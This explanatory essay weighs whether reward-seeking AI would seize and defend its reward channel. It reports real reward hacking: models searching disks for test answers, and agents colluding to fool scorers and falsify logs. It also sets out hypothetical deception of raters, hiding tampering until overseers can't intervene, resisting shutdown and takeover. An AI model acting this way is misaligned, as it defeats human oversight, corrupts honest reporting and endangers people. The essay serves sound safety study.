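# Whether a reward-seeking AI would seize control of its reward or be cheaply satisfied

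## Reward, episodes and the reward channel

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a program adjusts the system to make high-reward behavior more likely. Developers use this method heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. AI safety researchers worry that a model trained this way might come to want the reward itself, regardless of what happens to the work. Some expect such a model to take control of whatever delivers its reward and defend that control against people. Others expect it to care about its score on the present task, and think people could keep it content with very few resources.

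*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how models are usually rewarded for fixing bugs. The model gets a copy of a software project, a description of a bug and the ability to run commands, and it earns the reward if its work passes a hidden suite of tests. But sometimes the model can reach the tests, the program that runs them or a copy of the correct answer. Known ways to collect the reward without fixing the bug include deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and exiting early with a status that reports success. Gui gave a group of recent models 20 hard tasks in an environment with no network connection and no copy of the answer. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, and the search sometimes spread from the project's history to the whole disk. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,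 2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, many of them stuck on impossible tasks, worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer and to falsify their own logs.

A model like this may not want the score. Gui attributes the searching to a "learned shortcut" picked up in training environments that leaked the answer, and such a shortcut need not involve wanting anything. If the model does want the score, it might take over the machine that runs the tests, set its result to the maximum, and keep people out so they couldn't change it back, or it might do nothing more once the score was recorded.

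### How reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats this as a series of decisions, where the situation at each step is the prompt plus every token so far and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the model ends its response, when the whole response gets a score. The score may come from a test suite, a checker of mathematical answers, or a second model that predicts human ratings.

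The simplest update rule, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for language models, moves the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) in the direction

(R(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's weights that would raise that probability fastest. R(x, y) is the reward, and the baseline b(x) is a reference level, often the average reward on that prompt. Suppose the model tries to fix the same bug eight times and passes the tests twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With the average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the update multiplies the gradient for each passing attempt by +0.75 and the gradient for each failure by −0.25. The multiplier doesn't depend on how an attempt passed, so both passing attempts get +0.75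 even if one fixed the bug and the other only recognized the test inputs.

This procedure sends the reward, a number, to the training program, which uses it to change the model's weights. It does not send the number to the model, so the model may never receive it as input.

When rewards can arrive at several points in a task, the quantity that matters for an action is its return, the sum of the rewards from that action onward:

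G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + ...

The reward at step t is r_t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. Basic policy-gradient methods, the family to which the rule above belongs, strengthen each action in proportion to its return. Now let there be a single reward R, at the final step T. Every other term vanishes and

G_t = γ^(T−t) R

With γ = 0.99 and a task of 400 actions, the last action has a return of R and the first only about 0.018R. But developers training language models on human feedback normally set γ to 1 because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, they are optimizing the whole response rather than its separate tokens. With γ = 1, all 400 actions have the same return, G_t = R.

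*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the matching result for a training method that uses the average reward over several attempts as its baseline. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it was filler or part of the step that made the difference. If our coding model edits a test file at command 212 and the tests then pass, training strengthens the edit as much as the honest debugging before and after it. The same reward determines the credit for every command in the session, which is central to what an episode is.

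### Two meanings of "episode"

In everyday use, an episode is one run of a task, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith (2023) calls this the intuitive episode in *Scheming AIs*, a long study of whether AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He contrasts it with the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training actively pressures a model to care about the results of its actions. Training never penalizes a model for ignoring what happens after that span.

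Carlsmith points out that if training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, since no update could have depended on anything later. It may be far shorter. The episode's length limits the pressure that training applies, but not the goals the model develops. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still end up wanting gold coins for all time, provided that pursuing this goal earned enough reward within the ten minutes.

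The two kinds of episode can differ because of details in the training algorithm. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. Over many days, always giving yields ten times as much reward per day as always taking. Suppose the developers treat each day as an episode. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith cites, simple policy-gradient training produced selfish agents, as one would expect if the day were the incentivized episode. Another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time, so the incentive extended beyond a single day even though the developers had set the method to ignore later days. This happened because Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives will usually have received a gift from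 the day before, so Q-learning credits today's giving with reward that came from yesterday's.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. For a language model, that set need not match a transcript. Suppose the coding model submits its patch and then, in the same conversation, has to say whether it cheated. The tests determine the reward for the patch, and a separate check on the answer's accuracy determines the reward for the answer. The transcript reads as one task but contains two episodes, so when asked about cheating, a model that cared only about reward on the current episode would gain nothing by covering up for the patch. If the developers instead added the two rewards together and credited the sum to every token, the same transcript would be a single episode, and the reward for the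 earlier actions would also depend on the later answer. An episode can also span many transcripts if work from all of them feeds into one shared reward.

Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the incentivized episode, but warns that readers may assume the ordinary meaning and be falsely reassured. The definition is also harder to apply in some cases. For example, a supervisor might reward a model today for decisions that look likely to raise a company's profits over ten years. If the supervisor judges well, the model's best policy may be to really aim at those profits, even though the model is updated without waiting for them. Carlsmith still counts that aim as reaching beyond the episode, because the reward depends on the predicted consequences rather than the actual ones.

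### What delivers the reward

Many pieces of machinery and people sit between the model's behavior and the change in its weights. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the "reward process" includes the program that computes the reward, the mechanism that gathers its inputs, and any means by which users can update the program. Carlsmith's list also includes the storage of the reward in memory and its use in updating the weights. For the coding model, the reward channel therefore includes the test files, the script that runs them, the log of results, the database that holds the score, the training program that reads it, the underlying hardware, and the engineers who can change any part.

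An AI could interfere with its reward at several points. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which an agent pushes objects around and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Tampering with the reward function would mean altering the program so that, for example, rocks counted as diamonds. The agent could instead tamper with the function's input by giving the unaltered program a false picture of the grid. Likewise, the coding model could rewrite the grading script to always report a pass, or forge the log that the script reads. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing updates to the reward function as tampering. That includes keeping the engineers out after the score has gone up, which is the step that brings an AI into conflict with people.

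During normal training, all the parts of the channel rise together, so good test results come with a high logged score and a large positive update. Training alone therefore does not determine which part a reward-seeking model would care about, and Carlsmith expects models that fixed on different parts to behave quite differently once those parts no longer matched. In Redwood Research's example, a model that cared about the number used in the weight update would overwrite that number if a bug allowed it, even if the tests were failing and the logged reward was low. A model that cared about the logged reward would have no reason to do this.

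### Hacking, tampering, reward-seeking and scheming

Discussions of this subject often run together two kinds of behavior and two kinds of motive.

Reward hacking is the behavior of scoring well by a route the developers did not intend. It requires no concept of reward. An AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a case that does not count as reward-seeking.

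Reward tampering is also behavior, but it changes the reward channel itself. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude behavior that only games a reward function. For example, a command that rewrites the grading script is tampering, while code that recognizes the test inputs exploits a weakness in the tests without changing the channel. Writers do not always keep this distinction. Gui lists deleting tests as a way to hack a reward, but it is also tampering because the tests are part of the channel.

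Reward-seeking is a motive. Højmark and colleagues apply the term to a model insofar as it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Carlsmith separates those two cases with an analogy. One engineer likes getting good performance reviews. Another wants good reviews in order to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A third just wants to make good widgets and gets good reviews as a result. The dispute here is about the reward-seeker proper, which is like the first engineer.

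A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, seeks reward as a means to power, for itself or for other AIs. It earns reward now to keep training from changing its goals, or to put itself in a better position later.

A passing test does not show which of these motives a model has. A model might fix a bug honestly because it wants the bug fixed, because it seeks reward and finds honesty the easiest way to score, or because it is scheming and wants to look trustworthy. Cheating does not identify the motive either, since it may come from habit or from a desire for the score, and Redwood Research notes that even a schemer might cheat on tests if training would otherwise replace it with something that scored higher. A model that has not tampered with its reward may still be a reward-seeker, because it may never have had a way into the grading machine.

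### Where the two predictions part

The disagreement depends on three questions, one of which is whether the AI wants reward at all. Carlsmith observes that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, the model acquires. Carlsmith still considers reward a natural candidate, because a model that understood its training and aimed at reward would score well, while many other goals would eventually lower its score.

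Whether a reward-seeking AI would seize control of its reward also depends on how far ahead it cares about reward. Redwood Research notes that a model rewarded after building one small piece of software has little time to overpower anyone first. A model that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has much more time, and one that cares about reward in later episodes has even more.

The last question is whether force would get the AI more reward than cooperation. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne have argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would do best by seizing the source of its reward and guarding it. But the coding model can also get its score by fixing the bug, or developers could just give it one, and an attempt to seize the grading machine might fail. The answer then depends on how much more reward the AI would get by controlling the machine, and how much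 of the reward already on offer it would risk by trying.

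## The argument that a reward maximizer would seize and guard its reward channel

A reward maximizer is an agent that chooses the plan it expects to bring the most reward. Researchers argued well before today's language models existed that such an agent would turn against people. They considered idealized agents that pursue reward by definition and plan better than any existing system, and asked what these agents would do if they could access the machinery that produces their reward.

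### Agents that can alter their own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imagined agent with a "delusion box". The box sits between the agent and the world and changes each observation before it reaches the agent, following a program that the agent supplies. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, so an agent that wants reward can program the box to set the reward to 1 every time.

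The agent might not be sure that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau worked out how confident it would need to be. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves a real box alone. Trying the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box is real. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once

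P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If ordinary effort earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box is there. If ordinary effort earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. A higher reward for ordinary effort delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless that effort already earns the maximum. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them formally. According to *Delusion Box*, a reference entry on the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its reward channel.

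So far the agent poses no danger, since it could feed itself 1s and leave the world alone. Ring and Orseau then let the world change or delete the agent's code. In the simple case they analyzed, the agent's program either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The agent can now lose reward only by losing its code, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They also assumed that the agent still receives accurate information about the world alongside the fake reward, so unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and watch for threats.

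An agent does not have to seize control to survive. In one of their examples, the world temporarily deletes the agent whenever it takes a certain action, and a survival agent eventually stops trying that action and gives up exploring. They mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways a related agent might reach safety. Their result supports the claim that a reward maximizer would protect itself, but does not show how it would do so.

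Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the claim that protecting the reward channel would consume vast resources. John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technology, describes an AI whose final goal is to maximize its future reward signal, with later reward counting for less. The AI could seize its own reward circuit and fix the signal at full strength, which Bostrom calls wireheading. Bostrom expects it to then take control of all available resources to keep the signal there. He calls this infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns much of the reachable universe into equipment that serves a modest-looking goal.

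### Changing the reward program or changing what it sees

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function's inputs from tampering with the function itself. An agent that uses the delusion box tampers only with the inputs. A bug in some versions of Super Mario could allow tampering with the function. A player who makes the right sequence of moves can run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent might be able to use this to set its own score.

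Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to seize or guard its reward channel. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would raise the reward it observes. They use causal diagrams to look for this incentive. If no causal path runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to its reward, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the function. The diagrams can rule out the incentive but can't prove it exists, because a path shows only that tampering could raise the reward.

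A design that removes an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function can leave its incentive to tamper with the function's inputs. Suppose an agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. It gains nothing by rewriting the function to count rocks as diamonds, because the current function would still count them as rocks. But Michael Cohen, whose own argument is about inputs, objects in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that such an agent would still have an incentive to control the observations that go into the function. Everitt and colleagues also offer a remedy for tampering with inputs, but Cohen considers it unworkable in general because developers would have to give the agent a perfect model of its environment.

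### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

It is usually hard to give an AI a reward that measures what people want. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) sets that difficulty aside with a thought experiment. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and gives it to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number. It then picks the actions it expects to keep the number highest over the long run.

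After a while the agent has a record of past rewards, and at least two hypotheses fit it perfectly. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, these numbers have always matched, so the agent can't tell from the record which hypothesis is right. But an agent that believes the box hypothesis has to improve the world to get more reward, while one that believes the camera hypothesis could do equally well by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

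An agent with a lot of future reward at stake would want to know which hypothesis is right, and it gives up almost nothing by testing them. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper has 0.9 on it, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, which contradicts the box hypothesis and agrees with the camera hypothesis. From then on, the agent works to control what the camera sees.

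The agent is right that its reward arrives through the camera. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interviewer suggested that developers could teach the agent to disregard the paper by covering the camera a few times during training and telling it to ignore the resulting rewards. Cohen replied that the developers would need some signal for "ignore this", such as a button. Everything the agent has seen would then fit a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen allowed that enough such measures might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he wanted people to investigate this.

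Cohen and colleagues use the magic box to illustrate a general argument that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish a message from what the message is about. For example, people may send a high reward to tell the agent that the world is in a good state. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

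The paper test requires the agent to see its reward, which a language model may never do. It would more likely learn what its reward depends on by reading about how developers train models, or by inspecting the test scripts, than by watching its reward change.

### Six assumptions

The general conclusion depends on six assumptions. Four of them imply that the agent would want to control its reward channel, and the other two concern whether it would succeed.

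**The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.** People can think of the camera hypothesis, so the agent will too. Cohen gives the example of an agent that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must spend the early rounds guessing what produces points and checking its guesses. *General agents need world models* formally supports part of this, arguing that an agent that performs well enough across a varied set of simple tasks must have learned a model of its world. But that model need not include where reward comes from. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputes that trained agents aim at reward at all. Cohen answers that an agent can't become extremely good at collecting reward in general without trying to.

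**The agent is assumed to plan rationally under uncertainty and to gather information when the expected benefit outweighs what it gives up.** This gives it a reason to run the paper test. It would have no reason to if it assigned one hypothesis a billion times the probability of the other and planned only for its next five rewards. Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates this assumption. It judges each action by the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts, so it avoids ordinary experimentation.

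**The agent doesn't begin with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.** An agent with such a bias would dismiss the hypothesis without testing it. Cohen thinks a chess program would have this bias. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory that involves the planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that does varied work in the real world already needs a detailed picture of computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. The coding model from earlier is closer to this case, because it routinely works with test scripts and log files.

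**The agent can run experiments that tell the hypotheses apart with little effort or risk.** The risk includes people's reactions, since people who see an agent cover its camera might stop it from doing so again. Cohen expects a very capable agent to find an easy and discreet experiment, and doubts that its operators could prevent all of them.

If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably achieve it. Some sequence of actions would therefore probably give such an agent lasting control of its reward. An agent that can only move chess pieces may have no such sequence, but one that can write software, send messages and hire people has many more sequences to search through.

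**A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.** Cohen considers this almost true by definition. The opponents are people, who want to remain able to switch the agent off and need some of the same resources. The essay uses "dangerously advanced" for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and does not claim that AI with only human-level ability would pose this danger.

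### Why full reward isn't enough

An agent that has taped a 1 over its camera is already getting the highest possible reward. On the podcast Hear This Idea, the interviewer asked why it wouldn't stop there, or just change a line of its own code instead of taking over. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. An agent that cares about the long run therefore needs control over anyone who might interfere, and it should avoid doing anything conspicuous until they can no longer stop it. If Cohen is right, a very capable reward maximizer might show no sign of tampering until then.

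Even then, the agent could still lose its reward. Suppose it can receive at most 1 unit of reward a day and cares about the next million days. It has a 0.999 chance of keeping full reward throughout and, for simplicity, gets nothing if it fails. Its expected total is 999,000 units. Raising that chance to 0.9999 increases the expected total to 999,900, a gain of 900 units, even though the agent never receives more than 1 unit a day. An agent that maximizes its average reward also gains, because its expected average rises from 0.999 to 0.9999.

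The upper limit on reward does limit how much the agent can still gain. The next tenfold cut in risk, which raises its chance to 0.99999, adds only 90 units, and the one after that adds 9. But an agent that values only reward has no other use for the energy it spends on those last units, so any gain is worth pursuing if the attempt doesn't endanger what it already has. In Cohen's more extreme example, the agent would still take actions that raised its chance of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

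The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera sees a smiling person. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage such a camera. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. People could also die even if they didn't threaten the camera, because the agent would use the energy they need to grow food.

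Bostrom had made a similar point about goals with a fixed target. An AI that only has to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more, or builds a huge computer to check whether it has overlooked something. One proposed remedy is to let the AI stop when it is 95% sure. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom replied that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way people would find sensible. This objection is weaker than the one about certainty because it shows only that the AI might do something extreme, while an AI that always wants more certainty has a constant reason to.

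Switching the agent off may come too late. Cohen's essay describes an agent that first arranges for someone to run a second program, whose only task is to secure the reward channel. That program would keep guarding the channel after people unplugged the original computer. Cohen also doubts that other AIs would protect people. If they too are reward maximizers, the most capable one can offer to set all their rewards to the maximum in return for staying out of the way, and they have no reason to refuse. This doubt about other AIs doesn't extend to those trained only to imitate people, and Cohen regards imitation as a much safer basis for AI.

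Cohen recognizes a limit to the pursuit of security. An agent already almost certain of full reward would avoid untried operations, such as taking apart its own computer, because they might go wrong. The same caution would give it a reason not to attempt a takeover that might fail.

### How likely Cohen thinks the assumptions are to fail

Cohen's essay, an entry for a prize on AI risk, considers a future in which at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. For each assumption, Cohen gives the probability that it fails for at least a certain share of those agents. Cohen deliberately set these probabilities high, in the optimist's favor, so they are closer to upper limits than to Cohen's best guesses.

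| Assumption | Chance that it fails for at least this share of agents |
|---|---|
| Forms hypotheses as well as people do | 10% for a share of 5% |
| Plans rationally under uncertainty | 40% for a share of 40%; 10% for 80%; 5% for 90% |
| Has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis | 25% for a share of 35%; 10% for 75%; 3% for 90% |
| Can experiment cheaply | 30% for a share of 30%; 10% for 70%; 3% for 90% |
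| Has some way to take control of its reward | 15% for a share of 10% |
| Would beat weaker opponents | 5% for a share of 1% |

Cohen therefore gives a 30% chance that experiments are not worth running for at least 30% of the agents, but only a 3% chance that this is true for 90% or more. Even if most agents fail to meet the six assumptions, a single agent that meets them all could be enough for a catastrophe, so the essay's final calculation uses a different figure, a 10% chance that every agent violates at least one assumption.

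For the other four parts of the sum, Cohen gives 20% to governments enforcing laws against such agents, 15% to some group stopping them with weapons, spyware or less advanced AI, 13% to a group stopping them with a dangerously advanced AI of a safer design, and 3% to nobody careless ever running one. Adding all five parts as if no two could happen together gives at most a 61% chance of survival, and so at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. These figures are personal judgments, not measurements. Of the 61 points, 48 come from people stopping the agents and only 10 from the argument's assumptions failing by luck.

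Two of the exceptions Cohen grants are agents with short horizons and agents that have stopped learning. A short horizon casts serious doubt on the assumption that an agent loses little by experimenting. If it cares about only five more rewards, a test that uses up one of them sacrifices a fifth of everything it values, and it has little time to benefit from the answer. Cohen still expects many organizations to want agents that plan far ahead. This step of the argument doesn't apply to an agent that has stopped learning, since it can't draw a conclusion from an experiment, but Cohen expects few developers to give up the benefits of continual learning.

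The argument assumes that the agent has some way to intervene, and physical containment could provide a theoretical reason to rule that out. On the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen described an agent that works with a human operator in a sealed room and cares only about reward in the current episode. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so by the time the agent's actions can affect anything outside, it can no longer influence any reward it cares about. The arrangement would be inconvenient for any business that wants its AI to deal directly with the outside world, and Cohen doesn't expect it to become common without regulation.

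### The 2024 proposal to ban advanced long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) turned the argument into a policy proposal. They argue that if developers tell an advanced AI to maximize its reward and at some point withhold that reward, they give it a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the opportunity. They extend the claim to all "long-term planning agents", which include any algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those that better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Their central example is reinforcement learning agents with long horizons.

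Cohen and colleagues propose that governments bar developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They want governments to act before the agents are built because they doubt that tests would reveal the danger. An agent that can tell it is in a test has good reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that researchers might run successful tests for years on agents that can't recognize a test, and learn nothing about agents that can.

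The definition also covers harmless agents. Cohen accepts this and has said that some long-term planners could in theory be "magnificent". The case for a ban is that nobody yet knows how to build safe ones or check that they are safe. Cohen would relax the rules as the science improved.

This version of the argument doesn't need the magic box. The paper test explains how an agent unsure of its goal might settle on the reward signal, but if an AI already wants reward for its own sake, that step is unnecessary, and so are most of the assumptions behind it. In the same interview, Cohen gave a shorter argument, which he warned was not quite careful enough. He said that advanced reinforcement learners will be very good at maximizing reward, and that truly maximizing reward means eliminating potential threats to it.

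### How much rests on planning over the long term

Long-term planning is not one of the six assumptions because Cohen builds it into the description of the agent. In an essay, Cohen describes the result as applying to agents "planning over the long-term toward a goal in an unknown environment". On Hear This Idea, Cohen agreed that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way.

A small simulated world in *MONA* (2025) shows how an agent's horizon can affect whether it tampers with its reward. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera watches the hole and the episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. The agent can avoid this by pushing one box in front of the camera before pushing the others into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent that counts only its next reward has no reason to do it, while one that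 counts reward over the whole episode does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned that reward tampering might become a more severe problem in agents that act over longer timescales.

An agent also gains more from securing its reward the more future days it cares about. For example, an agent might face a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that someone cuts off its reward for good, and be able to remove this risk by giving up one day's reward. If it cares only about today, it expects 0.9999 of a day's reward by doing nothing, and would lose all of that by removing the risk. If it cares equally about the next 10,000 days, it expects about 6,320 days' reward by doing nothing and 9,999 by removing the risk.

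A steep discount has much the same effect as a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, reward 1,000 days away counts for about 0.00004 times as much as reward today. The agent would therefore have little reason to defend against a comet due in three years, even if it were certain to hit.

An agent with a short horizon could still tamper with its reward. The coding model could take a few seconds partway through a task to rewrite its grading script and collect the reward for that task, but it would have no reason to protect the altered script afterward. The argument that an agent would tamper therefore applies to a much wider range of agents than the argument that it would fortify its reward channel endlessly. The second argument requires an agent that still has future reward to protect.

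The horizon needed to make a takeover worthwhile depends on how quickly the agent could carry one out. A one-week horizon might be safe for an AI that would need years to gain control of the relevant infrastructure, but unsafe for one that could do it in a day. This is why Cohen's containment design adds a sealed room to an agent that already cares only about the current episode. Without the room, the agent might still use the outside world to raise its reward before the episode ended.

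Cohen argues for expecting long horizons mainly on the grounds that developers will want them. Much valuable work takes months or years, so an organization that wants an AI to run such a project has a reason to build one that plans over the project's full length. This makes it plausible that developers will build long-term agents, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on shorter tasks would come to care about its reward months later.

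## The argument that ordinary training would lead a reward-seeking model to take over

Cohen's argument begins with an agent that pursues reward by definition. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra reached a similar conclusion starting from a large neural network that a company trains with familiar methods. In this approach, which she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, developers give the network a wide range of work, such as writing software, playing games and advising businesses, and reinforce whatever earns good ratings from people or good automatic scores.

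She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can while taking only basic precautions, and if this training method eventually produces models that can do frontier science on their own. She finds the assumption about the training method plausible. She adopts the assumptions about companies to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, not because she believes them. In the comments on *Without specific countermeasures*, she put her overall probability of doom from AI at about 25%.

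### Alex and its raters

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model called Alex. Alex sees a computer screen and produces keystrokes. It first learns to predict what it will see next and to imitate people working at computers. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning to maximize its reward up to the end of the current episode. During this phase Alex stays on Magma's servers and has no live connection to the internet.

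Magma wants Alex to be honest and helpful, but its raters can only reward behavior that looks honest and helpful to them. When a rater believes something false and Alex knows better, Alex gets more reward for agreeing than for telling the truth. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when Alex would have lost reward for explaining that the Earth goes around the Sun. Alex could also flatter its raters, or offer quick fixes that cause problems later. For example, raters might reward Alex for making Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day without noticing that it had also become more vulnerable to a rare shortage.

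Complete honesty could at best earn Alex the same score as trying to look good to the raters, and only if Alex never met a training task in which it could tell that deceiving them would raise its score. If there are a few such tasks, Alex scores highest by always appearing honest while watching for chances to gain from deception. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

To get as much reward as possible, Alex, Cotra's hypothetical model, has to understand the people and machinery that produce it. Cotra doesn't think this would take brilliant insight, because Alex can learn something from every rating about what people like and what they overlook. She compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Magma, the company training Alex, would probably teach it that it is a machine learning model, because knowing this would make it a better assistant. Magma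 would also want Alex to automate machine learning research, which would include designing reward signals and building the websites where raters enter their scores.

One commenter doubted that training would push Alex to think about reward at all, because habits such as being polite and not hurting anyone would earn high ratings before Alex understood its situation and would keep working afterward. Cotra replied that in almost every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright. If she is right, training would keep pushing Alex in that direction, though perhaps only slightly each time.

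### The cycle of catching and retraining

Cotra expects ordinary safety work to fix most of the problems people can see, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a codebase, but not to remove Alex's reason for playing the training game. For example, Magma might have Alex answer questions from people who think the Earth is flat, and have better-informed people grade the answers. This would teach Alex not to pander to flat-earthers. But Magma would eventually run out of better-informed graders, so Alex could act as if the best available ones were always grading it, and deceive them only about things they would miss.

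The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay discuss more blatant cheating. Suppose Alex finds a flaw in the raters' website and makes each thumbs-down register as a thumbs-up. The trick earns a high reward at first, so training strengthens whatever led Alex to try it. When somebody at Magma notices, the engineers change the recorded reward to a large negative number and search old logs for similar cases. They also plant fake opportunities to hack the website and penalize Alex for taking them.

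This teaches Alex to avoid tricks that the engineers can find. A trick that nobody detects still earns a high reward, so training keeps favoring it. Alex may also learn to recognize traps. If it discovers a security flaw using knowledge of computer hardware that no human has, it can be fairly sure that the engineers didn't plant the flaw. As training continues, the engineers see fewer incidents, which is also what they would see if Alex were becoming honest. Cotra thinks optimists and pessimists could cite the same record for years as evidence for their views.

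The cycle also changes which reward Alex has reason to pursue. If engineers sometimes go back and correct old scores, only the final score after all corrections matters, so Alex has less reason to use a trick that someone may discover next month. Cotra expects that if Alex tries to seize power too early and fails, a large penalty would likewise teach it to be more patient.

She is less sure that Alex would hack the raters' website while still in the lab, because opportunities might be rare and ordinary manipulation might be easier. It would also depend on what Alex wants. A model that cares about short-term reward might hack the site as soon as it could, while one with longer-term aims might hold back for fear of discovery. If she is right, the model that cares about short-term reward would give its developers more warning.

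### Why Alex would secure its reward for good

Magma eventually connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet and puts them to work on research. They design better chips and improve their own software, which lets Magma run more and better copies. Cotra compares Magma's engineers to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The engineers can no longer judge Alex's individual decisions, so they reward it for crude signs of success such as rising profits.

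In the lab, Alex did best by mostly giving people what they wanted. Cotra argues that this stops being true once Alex is powerful enough. People can't give Alex the maximum reward all the time, because training only improves a model if better work earns more than worse work. Alex could therefore always get more reward by setting the reward itself. As the copies become more capable, their chance of success rises, until an attempted takeover has a higher expected reward than continuing to cooperate. (Mallen has since retold the story with an Alex that people pay.)

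Alex would have to keep control of its reward, because people who retook the datacenter could record a very negative score. If the takeover were fast enough, the engineers would also be unable to catch and retrain Alex, because they would lose control of its reward before they could penalize anything.

Alex would seize different things depending on which part of the reward channel it cared about. If it wanted a high number in Magma's records, it could capture the datacenter and edit the file. If it wanted particular people to enter high scores, it could take them hostage. If it wanted people to believe it was doing well, it could feed them forged logs and reports. Cotra regards all of these as cases of training generalizing well, since Alex would still be doing in the outside world what it learned to do in the lab.

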